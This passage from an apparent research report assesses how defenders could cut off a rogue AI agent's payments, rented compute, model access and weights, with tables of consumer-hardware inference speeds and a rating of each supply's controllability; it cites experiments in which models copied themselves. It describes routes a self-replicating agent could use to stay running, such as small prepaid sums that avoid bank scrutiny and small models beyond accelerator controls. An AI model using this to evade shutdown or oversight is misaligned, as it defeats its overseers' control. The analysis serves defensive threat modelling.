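A rogue agent would usually be harder for banks to cut off than the merchants in the spam studies, because it would be making payments rather than receiving them. Those merchants had to receive card payments, which only a few banks would handle for them. An agent renting a server could pay with a card from any of thousands of banks, and the merchant would be a legitimate cloud company whose account nobody wants to close.

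An operator could pay with a personal, company or stolen card, or with cryptocurrency where the supplier accepts it. The card's issuer can block the card, and the cloud company can refuse the payment. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in a wallet that its owner controls, but exchanges can refuse to convert it. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, can freeze the coins held at a particular address.

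Stopping payment is slower than disconnecting the machine if the customer has paid in advance. A prepaid balance of $1,000 would run one accelerator at $2 an hour for about three weeks. Sums this small are also unlikely to attract a bank's attention, unlike the monthly bill for a trillion-parameter model.

An agent that sold to the public would be a merchant itself, so the results from 2011 and 2012 would apply more directly. If it took freelance work, the freelance platform and its payment company could suspend its account. If it earned money from ransomware, the card networks would have little influence, and investigators would have to trace the cryptocurrency to an exchange.

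### Models that run on ordinary computers

All controls on accelerators depend on the model being too large for other machines. When a model does fit on an ordinary computer, its speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read the weights. To produce each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, it has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token:

maximum tokens per second = memory speed / size of the parameters used.

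Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models in Palisade's copying experiments, uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion. The table gives estimates for typical hardware in 2026, with each parameter stored in half a byte.

| Machine | Memory speed | Example model | Size of weights | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 16 GB of memory | 100 GB a second | 14 billion parameters | 7 GB | 14 tokens a second |
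| Gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card | 1,000 GB a second | 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 62 tokens a second |
| High-memory desktop with 128 GB | 250 GB a second | 122 billion parameters, 10 billion in use | 61 GB | 50 tokens a second |

Models below about 40 billion parameters fit on a good gaming computer, so controls on data-centre accelerators do little to restrict them. The controls are already becoming less effective for some models of around 100 billion parameters. Compressed models would be somewhat less useful to an agent than their size suggests, but Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's experiments, is well below 40 billion parameters. To stop an agent running on a model this small, defenders would have to rely on finding the machines and notifying their owners or internet providers.

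### The supplies compared

The table rates how well defenders could cut each supply for the three kinds of rogue AI deployment, with stolen keys and unprotected servers listed separately. The speeds are measured from when the controller has enough evidence to act. The ratings are inferences unless the last column lists direct evidence.

| Deployment | Supply to cut | Controllers | Likely speed | Ease of replacement | Harm to others | Strength of evidence |
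|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused account | Access to the model | One AI company | Minutes | Easy, through a new account or another company | Low, unless the ban is a mistake | Moderate: companies' published cases |
| Misused account | Payment | The AI company and the card's issuer | Hours to days | Easy with another card | Some honest customers blocked | Weak: studies of merchants, not buyers |
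| Stolen key | Access to the model | One AI company and the key's owner | Minutes to days | Easy while other leaked keys work | The real customer's software stops | Moderate: published cases |
| Unprotected server | Access to the model | Thousands of server owners | Days to weeks for each server | Very easy | Low | Moderate on supply, weak on removal |
| Self-hosted agent, large model | Rented accelerators | A few large cloud companies and many small ones | Hours to weeks | Hard | The customer's other work stops | Weak: records of ordinary hosting |
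| Self-hosted agent, small model | Rented or ordinary machines | Many hosting providers and owners | Hours to months | Easy | Low to moderate | Moderate: botnet records and laboratory tests |
| Self-hosted agent on future chips | Permission to run | One or a few licence issuers | Up to the length of the licence | Hard, unless older chips are available | Potentially very high | None: a proposal |
| Self-hosted agent, published model | Weights | Nobody, once copies exist | Minutes for the hub's copy | Very easy | Honest users lose a download source | Moderate: a few documented cases |
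| Self-hosted agent | Payment | Many banks, exchanges and suppliers | Days to weeks | Easy for small sums | Some honest customers blocked | Weak: studies of merchants, not buyers |
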